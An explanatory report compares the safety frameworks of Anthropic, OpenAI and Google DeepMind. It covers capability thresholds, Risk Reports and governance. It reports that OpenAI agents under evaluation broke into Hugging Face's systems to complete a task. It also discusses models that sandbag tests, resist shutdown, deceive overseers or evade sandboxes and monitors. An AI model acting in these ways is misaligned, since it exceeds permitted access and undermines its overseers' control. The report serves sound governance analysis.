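# The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared, and whether they can be standardised

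## What a frontier safety framework is and how the three came to exist

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it tests its most capable models for dangerous abilities, what it will do if it finds them, and who in the company decides. The frameworks cover severe dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up the building of their successors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework.

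Each company wrote its own framework, using its own terms, and at first no law required them to write one. So when two of them report that a model has or has not become dangerous in some respect, they may not mean the same thing. This has led to proposals for a common standard, and to disagreement over whether developers, governments or (for now) nobody should write it.

### The if-then commitment

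All three companies started from a conditional promise, which people in the field call an if-then commitment. In plain steps:

1. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous.
2. It tests its models for that ability, early and often enough to notice before harm is done.
3. If a model has the ability, or the developer cannot rule it out, the developer puts in place safeguards that it named in advance.
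4. Until those safeguards work, it goes no further. Depending on the danger, that can mean holding back a release or stopping further training.

Anthropic said in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below an acceptable level.

METR, a research non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave an example in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Suppose a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent anyone inside or outside the company from using the model to get that help. It would also have to prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without the developer's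 restrictions. If the developer cannot prevent the misuse, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security improves. If it can do both, it can keep offering the model, which matters because the same skills are useful in medical research.

Some abilities have no adequate safeguard yet. METR thought a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so bring such a danger closer.

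OpenAI went through these steps in public in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement, it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported later that month that many workloads related to Astra or cyber would stay on hold until they met a tougher security standard. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In August, OpenAI had acted simply because it could not rule these abilities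 out. But it had also written the threshold, chosen the tests and reached the verdict itself, and the if-then form does not prevent a company from doing so.

### The working vocabulary

A few terms recur in all three documents.

- A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability which, once a model reaches it, calls for stronger safeguards or review. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
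- An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. METR, for instance, studies whether AI agents can acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles.
- Elicitation is the effort made in testing to draw out the most a model can do. A tester who gives the model software tools and many attempts may find an ability that a single plain question would miss.
- Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools. If novices with a model complete a laboratory procedure that novices with only a search engine fail, the gap between the two groups is the uplift.
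- A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen for attempts to misuse a model, and grants exemptions to trusted users.
- A security level is a grade on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, for how capable an attacker must be to steal a model's weights. The scale runs from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom the makers of a novel biological weapon would otherwise need.

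### From an idea to three documents

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. METR, which had been consulting with several parties on responsible scaling, published its own account a week later and credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. METR wanted developers to settle five questions: which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe, which protections contain the risk, how they will catch warning signs promptly, whether they are ready to pause, and how others can check that they keep their commitments.

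METR expected the approach to appeal to people who disagree about the danger. People who favour a moratorium would get a halt once dangerous abilities appear, while those who find the worry premature could continue development until then. This works only if the evaluations are accurate. METR conceded that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms.

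METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer the policies as a replacement for law. It thought the policies could still give regulators procedures that companies had already tried and people with experience running them. METR revised its wording on this point in October 2023, after readers worried that it would seem to recommend scaling policies as a good substitute for regulation.

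Another difficulty, clear from the start, was that a cautious company would slow down while its incautious rivals kept going. METR proposed an escape clause that would let a developer continue scaling in some scenarios if it believed the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other means of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic gave the same collective action problem as its reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

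According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's framework tied each level of capability to a package of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next package in place in time. This version did not distinguish between what Anthropic would do alone and what it would do if others did the same.

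OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it described as a "living document". The framework graded each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would deploy a model only if the grade, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if the grade was high or lower. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels.

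In the same month, governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more have joined since. The summit spread the practice but did not prompt the three documents, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists as already published. An older list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows seven signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI and NVIDIA, which has since published one. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

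### What the frameworks have in common

METR has compared the published frameworks in three editions of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The August 2024 edition covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the March 2025 edition, METR checked whether nine newer frameworks contained the elements it had found in the original three. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers the same twelve companies, some of which had revised their frameworks. METR sorted excerpts under nine headings and recorded which companies had relevant passages for each.

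| Element | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | Frameworks with it, December 2025 | Companies without it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
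| Full elicitation in evaluations | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | None |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | 12 | None |

The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks include all nine elements. Across the wider group, the only elements that every developer includes are deployment safeguards, accountability and updates. Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, is the least common. This is a serious gap, because a developer that tests half-heartedly can place its model below a threshold that the model would cross under thorough testing.

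METR proposed the idea behind these policies and advises developers on them. It discloses on its *Featured Research* page that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models, though it takes no payment for assessing risks. The study's method is a larger limitation than these ties, because an entry under a heading means only that a company has written something on the subject. For elicitation, accountability and updates, METR counts a stated intention. It also cautions that some of the policies differ substantially.

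Frameworks with the same headings can have different requirements. Uplift, for example, makes sense only against a baseline, and the companies use different ones. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in the version that METR read for its March edition, used the online resources of 2023, and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 has a baseline without generative AI. The three companies could therefore run identical trials and report different amounts of uplift. The frameworks also list different dangers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind had thresholds for harmful manipulation and for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), while OpenAI's three Tracked Categories were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A framework is supposed to keep risk at an acceptable level,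 but METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on how to determine that level.

The December edition of the comparison is also out of date, because it uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and both companies have since replaced them. Anthropic's entry under "conditions for halting development" most needs rechecking, since Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and declines to commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

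### The versions in force

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI has moved more slowly. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still applied in early October 2026, although the company had announced a rewrite in August (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, The Next Web, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for the evidence the company thinks developers should assemble before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify these guidelines. A separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework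 as the foundation for that document.

| Company | Framework | First version | Version in force, early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, 19 September 2023 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta, 18 December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025 (rewrite under way) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 |

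## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to specific safeguards at specific levels of capability, and to stopping if it did not have them. The current version keeps few fixed triggers and mainly requires the company to argue publicly that the risk is acceptable and to disclose the evidence.

### The first design, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had defined two of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3, in detail. It had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to define them once it knew more about models at those levels.

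ASL-3 had a security standard, against theft of the model's weights, and a deployment standard, against misuse. In October 2024, according to its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) planned four layers of protection against misuse:

1. Access controls fit the safeguards to the customer, so that a vetted partner can work with looser filters.
2. Classifiers screen prompts and answers in real time, while the model is still writing.
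3. Slower monitoring programs go over the exchanges afterwards. A cheap model could scan them and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
4. If someone still finds a jailbreak (a way of getting the model past its restrictions), staff patch the hole and retrain the classifiers.

The first version also had precise rules for testing. Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months, for example, and its tests had to leave a sixfold scaling buffer, so that they would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. After a year, Anthropic checked its own compliance and found four shortfalls:

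- It had finished its latest evaluations three days late.
- It had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of many answers or prompting the model to reason step by step.
- In one domain, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions.

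Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than a minimal risk to safety. That is easy to accept for the three days, but the missing elicitation is more worrying because it may have led Anthropic to underestimate its models. Anthropic began to track such gaps, but dealt with the other problems largely by loosening or clarifying the rules. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, which Anthropic said its techniques could not reliably predict.

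Version 2.0 also began the move from evaluations specified in advance to arguments based on whatever evidence seemed best. Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold. It similarly rewrote the ASL-3 requirements to state what the safeguards should achieve, leaving the particular measures open.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards and, in version 2.2 of the policy, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than a theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic did adjust the standard just as it came due.

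### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

By early 2026, Anthropic thought parts of the first design had worked. It had built better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 requirements, and other developers had adopted similar frameworks. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act, but this had mostly not happened.

One reason was that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. It put the stricter safeguards in place as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave it little basis for asking the rest of the industry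 to do the same.

The upper levels raised a different problem, because a company acting alone might be unable to reach them. RAND considers its highest security level, SL5, currently impossible and thinks it will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed such protection, but it found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

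Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite for Anthropic, has a more basic objection to the old design: it put pressure on everyone involved to find that a model had not crossed the upper thresholds. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one, it would have had to slow down or stop, possibly for years, while its competitors continued. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, but he does not think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

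He also doubts that a pause by one company would alert others to the danger. A developer may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. If it pauses in between, it may look alarmist, and its rivals may find it easier to raise money and recruit. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future situation, but he objects to promising one in advance, when nobody can yet describe the right conditions.

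His last argument is that people in a company are more likely to do the work a goal requires if they can achieve it. Resistance to jailbreaks was hard but achievable, and people across Anthropic made time for it. Protecting model weights from the best-resourced states was so far from achievable that staff could only try ideas that were unlikely to succeed or carry on with ordinary improvements.

The argument about pressure is the most persuasive of these, but it also gives outsiders a reason to doubt Anthropic's earlier findings. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but admitted that the judgement was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

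### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main change was to separate Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the plans and recommendations side by side for four kinds of danger.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
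|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers | The same kind of argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security around SL4 |
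| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research and development | Ambitious security research, full logs of critical AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the models' own goals |

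For known weapons, Anthropic's own plan is close to its recommendation, which it expects to meet but doesn't guarantee that it will. The two differ more for automated research. The recommendation calls for controls that would limit even a chief executive who tried to get around the company's usage rules. Anthropic itself plans to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. That could expose a rogue insider, but it is a weaker commitment than promising to prevent the harm.

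Anthropic changed the starting point for future safeguards, but GovAI points out that it did not lower any already in place. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not keep up. Now it begins with a lower standard and adopts stronger measures if others do so or if it has a clear lead, on terms it sets out in an appendix.

Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as a name for protections it already has, but it no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, it asks developers for a strong argument. Anthropic recognises that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Two companies could therefore adopt the same recommendation and still apply different standards. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments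 and whether the arguments are good enough.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable and reports on its progress. They are not hard commitments, and Anthropic may change them. It says only that it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

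For example, in February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would achieve this by 1 January 2027. It reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September.

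This goal had a date, a benchmark and a real chance of failure, although Anthropic judged the result itself. Other goals were less demanding. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic could meet by starting the work. It marked this goal as achieved in April, then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic makes its main public argument in a Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model, as well as any model used only internally that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. Such internal models include, at a minimum, any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or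 within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds.

For each danger, Anthropic describes how the harm could come about, what its tests found, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It then has to say whether the benefits justify the overall risk. It must also report any Roadmap goals it missed and noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its last report. If Anthropic wants to proceed despite high industry-wide risk, partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must compare itself with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

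Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case on misalignment from eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. Four further claims support this second one, drawing on earlier models, adversarial training experiments, the training process itself and an alignment assessment. Anthropic lists the ways in which it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and it includes Claude's review of the assessment. Readers who disagree can identify the premise they dispute, which would be much harder if the report said only that a model was below a threshold.

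However, readers may not be able to check the evidence, because Anthropic can redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, and to keep dangerous information from the public. It must disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason, which may be very general.

### External review

Because of these redactions, Anthropic intends to show private versions of its reports to outside experts, who would publish their own assessments. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days on its reasoning, its conclusions and whether its redactions are reasonable.

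The policy makes this review automatic only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions are so extensive that outsiders cannot properly assess the conclusions. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange a review, public or private, only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The Trust is a body of trustees with a say in who sits on Anthropic's board. Anthropic calls the process an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

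Anthropic has begun to use outside reviewers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside review can therefore produce public disagreement on an important point.

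In the review, Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text, though METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR published a wider study of the company's research at the same time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about risk. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second concerns safety, but only people with access to the redacted material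 can tell how much each one explains.

### Who decides

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) carries out and interprets the policy, and approves relevant decisions on training and release. The RSO and the chief executive decide together whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do in response. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Ordinarily, the board and the Trust learn of a decision after management has made it. They must approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models. The board also approves changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust.

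Employees provide another check, since at least 200 of them receive the unredacted report and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic also commissions an outside compliance review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so a badly reasoned report could pass.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months:

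- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the threshold for automated research. It also made explicit that Anthropic may pause when the policy does not require it.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) strengthened the Trust, which can now request an external review, approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for novel weapons and the rules for analyses between Risk Reports.
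- Version 3.4 (8 July) changed the automated research threshold again. Steady overall progress no longer counts as crossing it, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This version also requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction, lets several reviewers divide a report between them, and allows a report to describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. Unredacted reports previously went to all staff with regular clearance, and now have to reach only the group of at least 200.

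Most of these changes are small, and some add oversight. The repeated changes to the automated research threshold matter more, because automatic external review depends on it. Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

### The dispute over the promise to pause

Critics of version 3 say that Anthropic turned a binding promise into a statement of aims. The new version drops the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which opened Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of complaints about the company, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of the company's decisions, including strict filtering of biological requests and the delay of its Mythos model. thezvi agrees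 that these decisions were costly. They are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, but Calvin's complaint was about what the company is obliged to do.

The old promise was weaker than many people believed. As GovAI explains, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went further and let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate. GovAI faults the company for letting people think the commitment was firmer.

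Researchers at GovAI disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny, and regulators might have intervened. A report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway will not cause the same reaction. The researchers also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable. They argue, too, that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

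GovAI became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed this would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but this would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer something else. GovAI prefers this last option, partly because it already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. It thinks the Risk Reports and Roadmap are valuable, especially because the reports cover internal models.

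Even so, GovAI thinks Anthropic could have made firmer commitments with little downside, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its Roadmap goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability. Much of Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments does not apply to these, because Anthropic could keep them whatever its competitors did.

The new policy's first large test came in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, citing its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had published a system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they leave unclear whether the rule on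 automatic external review now applies, because that rule depends on a particular model crossing the threshold.

That month, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without having promised to. But Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice, and Anthropic decides when it has done enough to end it.

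## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has kept the fixed capability thresholds that Anthropic largely gave up. Most of OpenAI's framework applies when a model is about to be deployed, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems.

### The beta version, 2023 to 2025

In the beta version of December 2023, OpenAI scored each risk twice on its four-level scale, once for the model as trained and once with safeguards added. It based its decisions on the second score, which testers obtained by rerunning the capability evaluations on the safeguarded model.

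OpenAI later called this approach flawed. A model that refuses to answer biology questions will get a low score, but someone with a jailbreak may still get the answers out of it. In version 2, OpenAI instead assesses how well each safeguard works. It also removed the Low and Medium levels, which had not affected its decisions in practice, and kept High and Critical.

### What version 2 covers

Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, deals with severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, this means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

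- Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the danger.
- Severe: the harm could reach the level in the definition.
- Net new: without frontier AI, the same people could not cause the same harm at the same scale or cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

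Capabilities that meet all five criteria form the Tracked Categories. One of these, AI self-improvement, used to be part of a wider category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI separated it because AI progress could speed up in ways that are hard to follow, and because self-improvement needs different tests.

Some capabilities worry OpenAI but do not yet meet the criteria. It studies these as Research Categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds.

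| Research Category | What the model could do | OpenAI's possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Behave differently in tests than in real use | Find a test method that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper limit on ability |
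| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage controls | Require safeguards that hold up against this, if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and Radiological | Help someone to create a nuclear or radiological threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

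Under the criterion of measurability, OpenAI can leave a danger without a threshold if nobody knows how to test for it. Four of the five Research Categories concern models that act on their own or mislead the people testing them. OpenAI's rules for these dangers were its least developed when its agents got out of control in 2026.

### The removal of persuasion

The beta also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in version 2. OpenAI argued that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria or its definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for model behaviour), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into influence operations.

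Critics can reply that OpenAI chose criteria that persuasion was bound to fail. Propaganda usually works gradually, by shifting many people's beliefs a little, so its harm is rarely instantaneous even when the total is large. Bans and investigations also deal with misuse after a model has been released. OpenAI said that it would keep studying persuasive abilities, but its framework sets no level of persuasiveness at which it must hold back a release.

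OpenAI's point about measurement is reasonable because it is hard to say how persuasive a model must be before it could cause thousands of deaths. But Google DeepMind set a threshold for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes the subject. This suggests that a company can assess manipulation even if it is difficult to fit into the Preparedness Framework.

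### High, Critical and the two reports

A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a High model, and suitable security while developing it. For a Critical model, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release, because a model that powerful could be dangerous inside the company if someone steals or misuses it, or if it is misaligned.

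OpenAI lists the security practices it requires for models with High capability, such as strict limits on access, isolated workloads and independent audits. Version 2 of the framework has no such list for Critical capability, but commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

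Two internal reports inform each decision. The first, a Capabilities Report, contains the results of automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test would indicate that the model may have crossed a threshold. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, testers use a version that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software they have. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities because people may later find better techniques.

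If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an evaluation by outside experts. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from first idea to release, and include practical questions about fixing problems in the laboratory.

The second is a Safeguards Report. For each way the model could cause severe harm in a given deployment, OpenAI identifies the relevant safeguards, gives evidence that they work and estimates the remaining risk. Against misuse, it could argue that:

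- users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks;
- monitors will catch them before they do too much harm; or
- only trustworthy people have access.

OpenAI makes separate arguments about a misaligned model. It could claim, for instance, that the model cannot cause the harm on its own, that it reliably follows instructions, or that people and other AI systems will notice and stop it. To test the last claim, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) could train an agent to be hostile and see whether the monitors catch it.

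This is more informative than a second score on the same exam. But the safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI gives no figure for how much remaining risk is too much. It leaves that judgement to the people who read the reports.

### The Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of senior staff from different parts of OpenAI. It reviews both reports, then recommends deployment, asks for more tests or proposes stronger safeguards.

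OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, and can report suspected breaches. Anthropic's chief executive has to make the main decisions jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer.

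OpenAI can bring in outside experts to test a model or its safeguards, but version 2 requires this only if the company thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testing is available.

In late July 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most serious risks. The Russian technology site iXBT, relaying a Financial Times report in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), wrote that other teams took over the biological and cyber work. Those teams may do it just as well, but the change left OpenAI without a separate team specialising in the most severe risks weeks before its first decision about a Critical model.

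### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the model attacked the target while trying to complete a task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Astra, which OpenAI later rated Critical, was not involved.

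OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. This is a basic weakness of safeguards that depend on capability thresholds, because a company that underestimates a model may also leave out the protection that would have caught the mistake.

The incident also exposed a gap in the framework's scope. Version 2 covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and important agents for internal use if they are a substantial advance. OpenAI can also choose to assess a model partway through development if it expects a severe risk. But even for a model with High cyber capability, version 2 requires safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment, and an ordinary research run or evaluation does not count as deployment. OpenAI could therefore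 give a model a demanding hacking test before the framework required a Safeguards Report on it.

To measure a model's full ability, OpenAI reduces the model's refusals and gives it good tools, so the model may be at its most dangerous during the evaluation. Version 2 of the framework includes isolation among its general security measures but has no separate rules for containing such a test.

OpenAI had recognised part of the problem in 2025, when it warned in version 2 of the framework that models able to get around sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or monitoring could make every other risk harder to control. But it linked this warning to Long-range Autonomy, for which it had not yet set thresholds.

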